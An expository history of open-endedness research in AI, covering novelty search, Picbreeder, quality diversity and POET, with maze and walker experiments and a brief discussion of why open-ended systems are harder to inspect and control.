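# Open-endedness as a goal for AI training, and what it means for safety

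## Training toward a fixed goal and training without one

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things and has no final result at which it would stop. Biological evolution is the standard example. Over billions of years it has led from something like a single bacterial cell to the present variety of life, and it shows no sign of stopping. Science, technology and art are similar. In artificial intelligence, "open-endedness" also refers to the research goal of building software that keeps producing new and interesting things in this way. Researchers who simulated evolution on computers developed this goal in the 1990s, and for a long time few people outside their circle had heard of it. It has since become part of mainstream machine learning and, by 2026, of the business plans of well-funded companies.

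Most AI training works on a different principle.

### Optimizing a fixed measure

Designers usually begin by choosing a number that stands for success. A procedure then adjusts the system until the number stops improving. Take a program that reads handwritten digits. At its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers call these strengths weights. An image enters at one end and a guess, say "7", comes out at the other. The designers have thousands of images for which they know the right answer, and their measure, the loss, records how wrong the network's guesses are on average. Training works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. If *w* stands for all the weights together and *L*(*w*) for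 the loss, one step is

*w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*)

where ∇*L*(*w*) lists the slope of the loss for each weight and η is a small step size. After many steps the loss levels off and the job is done. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this directed search: a formal objective expresses the outcome that the designers want, and the procedure tunes the system to meet it.

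Foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks, also start with training toward a fixed goal. In this first stage, developers train a language model to reduce its error in predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The finished model can do many things, but this single measure stays fixed throughout the first stage.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer for every step but the result is easy to score. The learner is an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and acts in them, and the rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy. A chess program's policy, for instance, takes a position and returns a move. The agent plays and receives a reward, which is a number such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

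An evolutionary algorithm doesn't need slopes. It keeps a population of candidates, for example 100 neural networks with random weights, and tests each one on the task to get a score, called its fitness. The algorithm keeps the best 20 networks (selection) and replaces the other 80 with altered offspring of those 20 (variation). Some offspring are copies of one parent with a few random changes to the weights (mutation), and others mix the weights of two parents (crossover). The algorithm then tests the new population and repeats the process. An algorithm like this normally has a target, which evolution in nature lacks, so it is more like breeding racehorses than like natural evolution.

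A search's open-endedness depends on whether a fixed target determines what the system keeps, not on the search method. Ecoffet and colleagues use "open-ended search" for any system set up to keep innovating, whether it uses mutation or gradient descent.

### Processes with no final target

In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) ask readers to think of life on Earth as a single run of an algorithm. An ordinary program stops once it has solved its problem or failed to, but this run has produced photosynthesis, flight and the human brain and is still going.

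Survival and reproduction can be seen as evolution's goal, but they differ from a fixed training objective in two ways. First, they don't specify what kind of organism will succeed. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that nothing in the requirement to survive and reproduce refers to intelligence, yet evolution produced human intelligence. Second, the challenge changes as organisms meet it. Stanley and colleagues give the example of trees, which created an opportunity for giraffes, whose long necks let them eat the leaves. Solutions in nature therefore create new problems, whereas a fixed dataset of handwritten digits stays the same however well a network learns to classify them.

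Researchers disagree about whether natural selection drove the growth of complexity in evolution. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) draw on biologists, including Gould and Lynch, who argue that life grew more complex largely as a by-product of random change, and that strong selection can even hold complexity back by weeding out every departure from what already works. Lehman and Stanley describe this view as controversial. An engineer who wants open-endedness should simulate competition for survival if the view is wrong, but may need only a steady supply of new forms if it is right.

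Science is the other favourite comparison. Researchers form a hypothesis from what they know, test it, record the result, and find that the result raises questions nobody could have asked before. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) take this loop as their model for future AI. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist prominent in the field, told Der Spiegel (2026) that open-ended algorithms work much as scientists do. The comparison is loose, because individual scientists and their funders usually have goals, though science as a whole has no endpoint. An open-ended process can therefore include plenty of goal-directed work, and many of the AI systems in this history combine the two.

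Kenneth Stanley, who has worked on open-endedness for more than two decades, defines a successful open-ended search as one that spreads out through a space of possibilities and "continues to produce interesting discoveries indefinitely", ideally ones that become more interesting the longer it runs. His definition appears in Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), a profile of the research group he leads there. Lisa Soros, another researcher in the field, says more briefly that observers of such a system will be surprised, but "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

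The first half of Soros's version excludes a program that prints random letters. It never prints the same page twice, but after a few pages a reader knows what the rest will be like and is no longer surprised. The second half excludes a system whose products stay baffling no matter how many of them people study. A good invention meets both conditions. Few people would have predicted the bicycle gear, but anyone who has pushed a bicycle up a hill immediately sees its use.

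Gears also show why open-endedness was hard to define exactly for so long. Stanley and colleagues observe that shifting gears looks like a real innovation only in a world with hills, and only to people who care about climbing them. Whether something is interesting seems to depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues included that dependence in their exact definition of 2024, which is based on how well a particular observer can predict a system's later artifacts (the programs, policies, proofs or other things it produces) from its earlier ones.

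### When the measure leads into a dead end

The main technical argument against always aiming directly for a known goal is that a measure of progress toward it can steer a search into a dead end. Researchers call this problem deception. Lehman and Stanley illustrate it with the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer tries to escape directly by pulling their fingers apart. To get free, the wearer must first push their fingers together, which looks like the opposite of escape.

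They also built a case that one can follow step by step. A simulated robot stands in a walled maze. Its neural network receives six readings of the distance to the nearest obstacles, plus a rough compass bearing on the exit, and controls the robot's turning and speed. An evolutionary algorithm breeds the networks, and each robot's fitness is

*f* = *b* − *d*

where *d* is the distance between robot and exit when time runs out, and *b* is a constant that keeps the score positive. In an empty room this is an excellent measure, since any robot that ends up nearer the exit scores higher. Now add walls, so that the corridor pointing toward the exit is blocked just short of it, while the real way out begins by leading away.

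Suppose *b* is 100. One robot drives up the blind corridor and stops 10 units from the exit, for a score of 90. A second robot takes the correct corridor, covers the first third of the route and runs out of time 80 units from the exit, for a score of 20. Selection keeps the first and discards the second. The next generation descends from robots in the blind corridor, and small mutations of their networks mostly produce robots that reach the same wall by a slightly different path. To do better, descendants would have to turn round and score worse than their relatives for several generations, but the algorithm would remove them for their lower scores.

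On the harder of Lehman and Stanley's two maps, evolution that scored robots by their distance to the exit found a way out in 3 of 40 runs, although each run could test up to 250,000 robots. Random fitness scores did about as well, with 4 of 40 runs succeeding. On the same map, a search that ignored the exit and rewarded only new behaviour did far better.

The experimenters could have avoided the trap with a better measure, such as the distance each robot had left to travel along the corridors. But calculating that distance requires already knowing the way out. A person looking down on a small maze can see the way out, but nobody knows the way to a goal such as "build a machine that can do original science".

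Another remedy is a curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that usually runs from easier to harder. A robot might first learn to leave a room, then to take one corner, then two. Curricula often work, but Lehman and Stanley object that somebody has to construct them by hand, which takes close knowledge of the steps the search was supposed to discover. Much of the later work in this field has been an attempt to make systems produce their own curricula.

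Lehman and Stanley report that some earlier researchers thought the importance of deception was exaggerated, while one concluded that no problem is truly challenging without it. The digit reader shows that plenty of useful goals give no trouble, and training on next-word prediction has made language models very capable. The case for open-endedness therefore depends on the claim that the most ambitious goals are more like the maze than like reading digits. Lehman and Stanley offer this as a rule of thumb, and results from two mazes cannot establish it.

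### Stepping stones

The second robot in the maze, which scored 20, was a stepping stone, the field's term for an intermediate result that leads to a later success without resembling it. The best-known example comes from Picbreeder, a website that Stanley and students launched in 2007. Visitors picked the images they liked from a computer-generated set, and the program bred new images from those. One line of descent ended in a convincing picture of a skull. *Searching for / utilizing diversity*, a chapter in a textbook on evolving neural networks, lists some of its ancestors, which looked like a crescent moon, a comet, a drop of water and a mask. Nobody along the way was trying to make a skull. Researchers later used an evolutionary algorithm to try to reproduce that picture, scoring each candidate by its closeness to the original. The results approached the general outline but missed most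 of the details.

This striking comparison proves less than people sometimes conclude from it. The researchers chose the skull as a target after Picbreeder's users had already found it, and there is no reason to think the users would have reached a different picture named in advance. The example supports the narrower claim that selecting for resemblance to a target would cut off the paths to some results early, and that a search that keeps odd intermediate results can reach them.

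Many open-ended systems keep past solutions in an archive, from which the search picks starting points for new ones. If a conventional evolutionary algorithm were breeding fast runners and produced a precursor of wings, it would discard the precursor for not running any faster. An archive would keep it available. Thomas Sheppard, now a member of Stanley's group, met the same situation with real materials as an undergraduate intern at a company that made synthetic diamonds. According to Lila Sciences, the company used machine learning to optimize its recipes and expected staff to throw out poor batches. One batch looked so odd that Sheppard kept analysing it, and the rejected crystals turned out to be the ones the company needed.

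### Two questions

Hughes and colleagues argue that very capable AI needs open-endedness, because an AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks would have to make its own discoveries, and training on a fixed stock of human data will not get it there. Investors have begun to fund a similar idea. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up, launched on 13 May 2026 with $650 million in funding. SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) puts its valuation at $4.65 billion. In its announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company predicted that the fastest path to superintelligence will be AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. Tim Rocktäschel, one of its founders, is also an author of Hughes and colleagues' 2024 paper. That overlap is a reason to look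 for evidence from people with less at stake, though it does not make the argument wrong.

The other question is whether anyone can keep such a system safe. Designers can write down a fixed goal, inspect it and correct it, even if it is a bad one. A system that people value for its surprises gives designers less to inspect and correct. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a basic tension between creativity and control, and Hughes and colleagues, who want such systems built, concede that they are "increasingly unpredictable by design". According to *Liron Shapira vs Ken Stanley on Doom Debates*, a review of a debate on the dangers of advanced AI, Stanley expects superintelligence to be open-ended and considers this, rather than optimization, the root of the risk. If Stanley is right, precautions designed for a machine pursuing a single goal would miss much of the danger.

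## Digital evolution and the search for novelty, 1990 to 2015

The first people to try to build an open-ended process in software worked in artificial life, a field that studies living things by making imitations of them. They usually built a small simulated world, put something in it that could copy itself, and set no goal beyond survival and reproduction. They hoped new forms would keep appearing, as they have on Earth.

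### Tierra and its parasites

The best-known of these worlds is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. It held short computer programs in a shared block of memory that Ray called the soup. The programs ran on a simulated computer with its own machine language, so they couldn't spread to real machines. Ray wrote a single ancestor, 80 instructions long, that only reproduced. It found its start and end in memory, calculated its length, and copied itself one instruction at a time into free space. Random errors produced variants. The programs competed for memory and processor time, and when the soup filled up, Tierra deleted some of them, mostly the oldest. A variant that copied itself faster therefore left more descendants.

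Parasites soon appeared. These programs had lost much of the ancestor's code and couldn't reproduce on their own, but they could copy themselves by running the copying code of a complete program nearby. Hosts evolved that resisted the parasites, and later came hyper-parasites, which exploited the parasites. Ray's university magazine, Messenger, reported that some hyper-parasites later reproduced in cooperating groups by passing control of the processor from one to the next, and that a cheat then evolved that kept control when its turn came. Ray had planned none of this, and safety researchers later treated such surprises as a warning.

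But the arms race stopped producing new kinds of program. Lehman and Stanley report that novelty was hard to sustain in Tierra and in all the worlds modelled on it. PolyWorld simulated a plain where creatures with small neural networks for brains had to find food. Flocking and foraging emerged without being programmed, but then innovation slowed there too.

One explanation is that these worlds offered too few possibilities. A Tierran program could do little besides copy itself or exploit another program's copying. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of a simulated world whose inhabitants are language models, argues that the limited material of the classical worlds left little room for one change to build on another. Many researchers of the period had reached a similar conclusion and called for more detailed, lifelike worlds.

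### How to tell that evolution has stalled

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard wanted to measure whether a world had stopped producing anything new, a judgment that is otherwise partly a matter of taste. They introduced evolutionary activity statistics in 1991 and developed them with colleagues over the following years. The method is based on the idea that selection preserves what is useful. The researcher picks a kind of component to follow, such as a genotype (one exact version of a program's code), and gives each component a counter that rises by one for every time step it exists. A genotype that lasts 500 steps has an activity of 500, while a failed mutant that disappears after three steps has an activity of only 3.

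Some components last through luck, so the researcher also runs a "neutral shadow", a copy of the simulation with the same rate of births and deaths but with survivors chosen at random. Components count as adaptive only if they last longer than expected from the shadow run. The researcher can then plot how many components exist at once (diversity), how much activity they have on average, and how often new ones qualify as adaptive. If new adaptive components stop appearing, evolution has stalled. If they keep appearing while diversity or average activity grows without apparent limit, the system belongs to the highest class. Bedau and his colleagues placed the fossil record in this class.

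Geb, an artificial world built by Alastair Channon, passed this test. Yet Lehman and Stanley say that Geb and the other systems that passed don't seem to approach nature's diversity or complexity, so the statistics apparently capture less than people had hoped. The statistics also depend on what researchers choose to count. A researcher who tracks single genotypes could miss when Tierra's hyper-parasites began to cooperate, because the novelty was in the group. *TerraLingua* raises the same objection to most definitions of open-endedness, which fix what to measure in advance even though an open-ended system may produce a kind of novelty nobody thought to measure.

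A measurement of this kind also doesn't tell anyone how to build a better world. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions that any such world would have to meet:

1. Individuals must pass some non-trivial test before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways of passing that test.
3. The individuals themselves must determine how and where they interact with the world.
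4. Their bodies must have no limit, in principle, on size or complexity.

The first condition sets a minimal criterion, a pass mark that a candidate must meet to be kept or to reproduce. Unlike a fitness score, it doesn't rank the candidates that pass. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) describes the criterion on Earth as, in effect, surviving and making a copy of oneself. In Chromaria, the world that Soros and Stanley built to test their conditions, a coloured creature can have offspring only after planting itself somewhere with colours like its own. It then adds its colours to the landscape, so creatures that had nowhere to settle before may find a match, much as trees made it possible for giraffes to evolve.

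Soros and Stanley found that Chromaria stagnated when it failed to meet one of the four conditions. Such controlled results were rare in this field, but this one comes from a single simulated world. Even if all four conditions are necessary, they may not be enough to prevent stagnation.

### Rewarding difference

Lehman and Stanley had already taken another route, first in a 2008 conference paper and then in a full account in 2011. They reasoned that if people wanted a steady supply of new forms from open-ended evolution, a search could reward novelty directly, without an artificial world. Their algorithm, novelty search, replaces the fitness score in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with a measure of how much each candidate's behaviour differs from earlier behaviour.

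The experimenter must first decide how to describe a behaviour. For the maze robots, Lehman and Stanley recorded only where each robot stood when time ran out, which makes every behaviour a point on the map. The algorithm then compares this point with the end points of the other robots in the current population and with those in an archive of past robots that were unusual when they appeared. It finds the *k* nearest of these points and takes their average distance, a quantity called sparseness:

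ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ dist(*x*, μᵢ)

Here *x* is the new robot's behaviour, μᵢ is its *i*-th nearest neighbour, and *k* is a number the experimenter sets by trial and error. A high ρ means few robots have ended up nearby. If ρ exceeds a chosen threshold, the robot enters the archive. The robots with the highest ρ become parents of the next generation, and the cycle repeats. The exit does not affect the scores. The program checks separately whether any robot has reached it, and stops when one has.

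Scoring by sparseness, with *k* set to 3, reverses the ranking of the two robots that scored 90 and 20 when fitness meant closeness to the exit. The robot in the blind corridor has its three nearest neighbours 1, 2 and 3 units away, so its sparseness is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. The robot that covered the first third of the correct route has its nearest neighbours 20, 25 and 30 units away, so it scores 25. (Lehman and Stanley squared the distances in their maze, which widens the gap but leaves the order the same.) The second robot now has the offspring, and with a threshold of 10 it also enters the archive. After a few of its descendants have stopped at the same spot, a newcomer there also scores about 2, while a robot that gets further along the route still scores high. The search therefore spreads into every part of the maze that its robots can reach, including the part that contains the exit.

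Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why novelty search is more than a slow way of trying everything. First, many different networks drive a robot to the same spot, so there are far fewer behaviours than networks. Second, the evolutionary algorithm they used, NEAT, starts with very small networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection. Simple behaviours therefore tend to come first, and more complicated ones appear once the simple ones are no longer rewarded.

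### Mazes and walking robots

The experiments compared novelty search with a version of the same algorithm that used the same settings but scored robots by their progress toward the objective. The maze experiments also included a third version that scored robots at random.

| Task | Novelty search | Search toward the objective | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze, 40 runs each | 40 solved, after 18,274 evaluations on average | 40 solved, after 56,334 evaluations on average | 21 solved |
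| Harder maze, 40 runs each | 39 solved, after 35,109 evaluations on average | 3 solved | 4 solved |
| Harder maze with two outer walls removed, 100 runs each | 5 solved | 2 solved | not tested |
| Walking on two legs, 50 runs each | 4.04 m on average, best 13.7 m | 2.88 m on average, best 6.8 m | not tested |

An evaluation is one robot's attempt. The random scores matter because they rule out the suspicion that novelty search succeeds only by wandering about.

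Walking was the more demanding task. A simulated robot with two legs and no torso had 15 seconds to get as far as it could, and its network received only two signals, indicating whether each foot was touching the ground. Most early robots fell over. Scoring them by distance favoured those that fell furthest forward, which is a poor start for learning to walk. Novelty search recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second and rewarded any new pattern, including new ways of falling. Once the search had exhausted the easy ways of falling, robots had to stay upright for a while to do anything new. About 80 per cent of novelty search runs ended with a rhythmic gait, while more than 40 per cent of the distance-driven runs got stuck on robots that took fewer than four steps.

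Four metres in 15 seconds is still a modest walk. Engineers who evolve walking robots usually help the search, for instance by forcing the two legs to move symmetrically, but Lehman and Stanley deliberately left out such help. Novelty beat distance as a reward when neither had such help, but this doesn't establish that novelty search beats good engineering. Lehman and Stanley also warn against concluding that it is simply better than searching for an objective.

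### What novelty search takes from its designer

Novelty search has no objective, but the designer still has to decide which differences in behaviour count. In a maze, the robot's final position is a very good choice, because solving the maze means reaching a particular position. A designer who recorded average speed instead would have bred robots with many different speeds, and perhaps none that solved the maze. The choice of what to record therefore builds in some knowledge of the task.

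Lehman and Stanley tested how much this choice matters and found that coarse descriptions did surprisingly little harm. When they divided the harder maze into a grid and recorded only the square where a robot stopped, the search slowed noticeably only on the coarsest grids. The worst of these, with 16 squares, required about three times as many evaluations as before, but the search still did far better than the objective-driven one. Describing each robot by its distance from the exit was much worse, with 11 successes in 40 runs. That description treats two robots as identical if they are equally far from the exit, even when one is in a dead end and the other is on the right path, so the search can discard the one on the right path.

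A second objection is that novelty search should get lost when there are too many ways to be different. The evidence is mixed. When Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times during its run, describing its behavior with 400 numbers, performance barely changed. But removing two outer walls of the maze almost ruined performance, because robots could drive off into the empty space outside, where every stopping place was new but reaching it didn't help them learn to navigate corridors. The number of measurements seems to matter less than whether the environment limits pointless ways of being different, as walls and gravity do for robots. Lehman and Stanley suspect that novelty search would need artificial limits to sort images into categories, because that task has no comparable constraints.

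### Picbreeder

Visitors to Picbreeder, the website that produced the skull picture, judged the images themselves, so nobody had to write down which differences mattered. A visitor saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, and got a new set of offspring. Anyone who liked a result could publish it in a public gallery, where others could continue breeding from it. The gallery served as an archive, and the selection rule was whatever visitors found interesting.

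Each image came from its own small neural network, called a compositional pattern-producing network. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running it for every pixel produces the whole image. NEAT changed the networks each generation and gradually made them larger.

Most possible networks of this kind draw shapeless blobs, yet the site's users found thousands of recognisable or striking pictures. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, say that users reached most of these pictures through earlier images that didn't resemble them. Someone breeding an egg might notice that one image looked slightly like a teapot and breed from that instead. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried breeding toward finished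 Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and repeatedly failed to reproduce the skull. When runs did reproduce an image, their networks had more neurons and connections than the originals.

It is unclear how far this depends on human visitors. Earle, Arulkumaran and Risi (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026) rebuilt the site, replacing the people with AI models that can interpret images. They then varied how random the models' choices were and how much the models differed in behaviour, to find out what might explain the gap between the human and AI versions.

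### Why greatness cannot be planned

In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman extended these findings about stepping stones to ambitious goals of every kind. They focused on ambitious goals because, as their chapter *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* explains, the more ambitious the objective, the less information its score gives about which way to go. They advise keeping whatever is interesting and seeing where it leads. In slides for a 2014 workshop, Stanley asked whether a search might do better to "collect stepping stones instead of worrying where it is heading", and drew consequences well beyond computer science. The drawback is that someone who searches this way may find great things but can't say in advance which ones.

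The moon landing is an obvious counterexample, since a government announced the goal and engineers reached it within a decade. A defender can answer that rockets and computers already existed in 1961, which made the moon a nearby target, and that nobody could have planned the trip in 1800. This is fair, but if every planned success is taken to show that its goal was near, no success can count against the argument. Testing the argument requires a way to tell beforehand which goals are near, and the experiments with mazes and pictures don't provide one.

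Picbreeder's users had tastes and could recognise a face in a blob, so they weren't aimless either, but they had no shared final target. The site's results support letting many people follow what interests them, which is a weaker conclusion than saying that goals hinder discovery.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In 2025, Kumar and colleagues, including Stanley and Lehman, returned to Picbreeder to test whether the way a network is produced affects its internal structure. They rearranged the network that draws the skull into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then took a second network with the same layout, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting every weight to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps, the second network drew what looked like the same skull.

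The two networks were very different internally. Every neuron responds to every pixel, so each neuron's activity can be displayed as an image. In the Picbreeder network, these images are symmetrical from the early layers on, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, they form an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the face match only in the final layer. When the researchers varied single weights, one weight in the Picbreeder network opened the skull's mouth and another made it wink, while varying weights in the trained network warped the picture.

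Kumar and colleagues call the disorderly arrangement a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent interfere with each other. They suggest that the difference comes from the networks' histories. The skull's ancestors had become symmetrical long before any of them looked like a face, and later images inherited that symmetry, while the network trained by gradient descent was fitted to the finished picture from the start.

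Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same flaw. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers all three times it was asked, but got the sum wrong all three times when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. It seemed to have separate procedures for the same calculation. Its successor, GPT-4, didn't make this mistake, but they acknowledge that they can't tell whether it had learned a single procedure or just covered more cases. They present the comparison between a network that draws a single picture and a language model as an analogy.

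The comparison is also limited to three pictures: the skull, a butterfly and an apple. The evolved networks differ from the trained ones in several ways at once, since people selected them, they started small and grew, and they had no fixed target. Breeding toward a target produced oversized networks, which suggests that the lack of a target mattered most. But people like symmetry and may have introduced it through their choices, so an automated search that doesn't favor symmetry might not produce the same order.

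Researchers can more easily test whether the difference matters in practice. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) retrained both kinds of network to change only part of a picture, for instance to open the skull's mouth and close it again, 30 times over. The rest of the face stayed largely intact in the Picbreeder network but decayed in the trained one. When the target was an arbitrary X painted over one side of the skull, both kinds lost much of the original image. Most of the targets were made by varying a weight in the Picbreeder networks, which gave those networks an advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore also tried targets from an image-editing model. The result held for a smaller nose and a different open mouth, though not equally well for every target.

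The suggestion that such order requires open-ended search looks weaker than it did in 2025. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) got partly orderly networks from gradient descent by choosing the right number of layers and pruning neurons that duplicated each other. They scored networks by the share of weights that can be disturbed while an AI judge still recognises the object. Their best networks scored between 0.18 and 0.28 on the three Picbreeder pictures, while three standard pruning methods scored zero. However, none of these best networks reached the Picbreeder solution.

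In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. Its internal representation of a butterfly picture became far more regular. In a separate test on a type of arithmetic, a small network trained this way needed about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps to learn to solve problems it hadn't seen. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that a suitable addition to gradient descent may be enough, without open-ended search. Lehman and Stanley, who first raised the possibility that open-ended search was necessary, also co-authored this paper.

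### Bringing quality back

Another weakness of novelty search is that it doesn't reward refining a solution. Once it finds a robot that walks, a slightly better version of the same gait hardly counts as new. Researchers soon began to reward novelty and performance together, and this work grew into quality diversity, a family of searches that collect many different solutions, each good compared with similar ones.

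The simplest and best-known member is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a performance score and a few features in which solutions should differ. For a two-legged robot, the score might be distance walked, and the features might be the share of time each foot spends on the ground. If the user divides each feature into ten bands, the grid has 100 cells. The algorithm fills some cells with random robots, then repeatedly picks a robot from the grid, makes a mutated copy, tests it, and works out which cell the copy belongs in. The copy goes into that cell if the cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the robot already there.

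In MAP-Elites, if a cell holds a robot that walks 2.1 metres, a new robot of the same kind that walks 2.6 metres replaces it. A robot that hops on one leg and covers only 0.4 metres still gets its own cell if no earlier robot has hopped, and its descendants may become good hoppers or, after enough changes, better walkers. Solutions compete only with others of the same kind, so the grid keeps both stepping stones and the best solution found so far of each kind.

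The user gets a map of possible solutions instead of a single best one. Mouret and Clune point out that this is useful when circumstances change. If a robot's normal behaviour stops working, a new search can start from the alternatives in the map. They called their first experimental data preliminary and asked readers not to draw firm conclusions about performance.

MAP-Elites still relies on somebody to choose the features, and large behaviour spaces are again a problem, this time because they have so many cells to fill. With ten bands per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. Each cell needs at least one evaluation to fill and many more to fill well. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledged that the method needs many evaluations. They proposed reducing the number by using what the best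 solutions have in common, since elites that behave differently often have similar genes.

The grid also limits how open-ended the search can be. Its features and task stay fixed, so it can fill up until nothing in it improves. For example, a two-legged robot on flat ground has only so many ways to walk. POET, a 2019 algorithm, later got around part of this limit by changing the ground as well.

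## Environments that evolve with the agents, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, some of the researchers behind novelty search and MAP-Elites began building systems that generate problems as well as solutions, to get past the limits of a fixed task.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, improved by playing against itself, so its opponent got stronger whenever it did, but the rules of Go stayed the same. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argue that the environment has to change too, because no amount of competition over a fixed task like Go will produce a system that can write poetry or invent mathematics.

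Minimal criterion coevolution, which Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2017, evolves the environment along with the agents. The algorithm breeds two populations, one of mazes and one of neural networks that steer through them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. Over a single run, the mazes grew more complex and the networks continued to solve them, without an archive or a description of behaviour chosen by the experimenters.

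Wang and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this algorithm. Once a network has solved a maze, the algorithm does not favour better solutions. It also keeps a new maze only if an existing network can already solve it, so it discards mazes that a network could have learned to solve with a little practice. Their own algorithm, POET, includes this practice.

### One cycle of POET

The problems in POET are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, seen from the side. A small neural network receives 24 readings, including ten distance measurements and the positions of the joints, and controls four motors in the hips and knees. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses a few for tilting its body or working its motors hard. It loses 100 points if it falls, which also ends the attempt. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points, which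 requires a reasonably efficient gait.

A short list of numbers describes each course: the heights of its stumps, the widths of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one flat course and one network with random weights. It then builds up a population of as many as 20 courses, each with its own network, by repeating this cycle:

1. Mutate. Any course whose network scores at least 200 may have offspring. The program copies such courses, randomly changes some of their numbers, and gives each new course a copy of its parent's network. It makes up to 512 of these at a time.
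2. Apply the minimal criterion. Each copied network tries its new course. If it scores below 50, the course is too hard for now, and if it scores above 300, the course is too easy. The program deletes both.
3. Rank the remaining courses by novelty. This is the sparseness measure from novelty search, applied to the numbers that describe a course, with the five nearest neighbours drawn from current courses and an archive of retired ones.
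4. Admit a few, starting with the most novel. Every network in the population first tries the new course, both as it is and after one training step on it. The best of them becomes the course's partner. The program checks the minimal criterion again at this point, because a network from elsewhere may find the course trivial. If the population is now too large, the oldest courses retire.
5. Optimize. Every network gets one training step on its own course.
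6. Attempt transfers. Every network tries the other courses, and where a visitor beats the resident network, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

The program trains the networks in every cycle but attempts mutations and transfers only at set intervals. Suppose the first network has learned to cross flat ground and scores 240. The program can now create mutated copies of its course. On one with low stumps, the copied network scores 120, so the program keeps the course. On another with much higher stumps, it falls early and scores 10, so the program discards the course. The program may try that course again later, when the population includes networks that jump better.

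The training step uses a method called evolution strategies. If θ stands for a network's weights, the program makes *n* slightly altered copies, tests each on the course, and moves θ toward the alterations that scored well:

θ ← θ + α · (1/(*n*σ)) Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ *E*(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here εᵢ is a random set of changes to the weights, σ sets how large the changes are, *E* is the score on the course, α is the step size, and *n* was 512. Each network therefore pursues a fixed objective on its own course, but the growing collection of courses has no fixed target.

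In one run, a transfer from a harder course led to a better solution on an easier one, the reverse of the order a teacher would choose. On the original flat course, the walker had learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up, which works on flat ground and isn't improved by small changes. At iteration 400 the flat course produced an offspring with small stumps, which started with the shuffling network. The walker kept tripping there, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175 a copy of this upright network returned to the flat course and replaced the shuffler. After 3,000 iterations of training it scored 349 there, against 309 for a shuffler trained for as long without transfers.

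### What happened without the detours

Wang and colleagues tested whether their walkers could have learned the same skills more directly. They trained new networks from scratch on courses that POET had invented and solved, using the same optimizer and five runs per course. The best of the five runs scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with very rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps, all far below the 230 needed. The networks had learned to walk up to a serious obstacle and stop, which avoids the penalty for falling. Like the robots in the blind corridor, they would have had to get temporarily worse in order to improve.

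The second control trained the networks on a curriculum that began with flat ground and made the course harder in small steps, raising each obstacle setting at random intervals until it matched the target. A network moved to the next step when it scored 200, the same score that lets a course reproduce in POET. The curriculum often worked for the easiest group of targets, but for the two harder groups it ended well short of the courses that POET had solved.

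These results favour POET somewhat more than a fair comparison would. Each curriculum attempt got as many training steps as POET had spent along the target's line of descent, including transfers. That excludes the training spent on branches that contributed nothing to the target, which someone who wanted only that course would also need to run. As with the Picbreeder skull, the researchers also chose targets that the open-ended process had already reached. They acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance.

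The third control avoids both problems because it compares POET with and without transfers. All three runs with transfers invented and solved courses in the hardest group, which combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground, while the three runs without transfers produced none. In each run with transfers, POET tested networks from other courses as replacements roughly 19,000 times, and about half of those tests led to a replacement. Transfers therefore seem to explain POET's success on the hardest courses, though only in a narrow world with a single body, a few kinds of obstacle, and upper limits on all of them.

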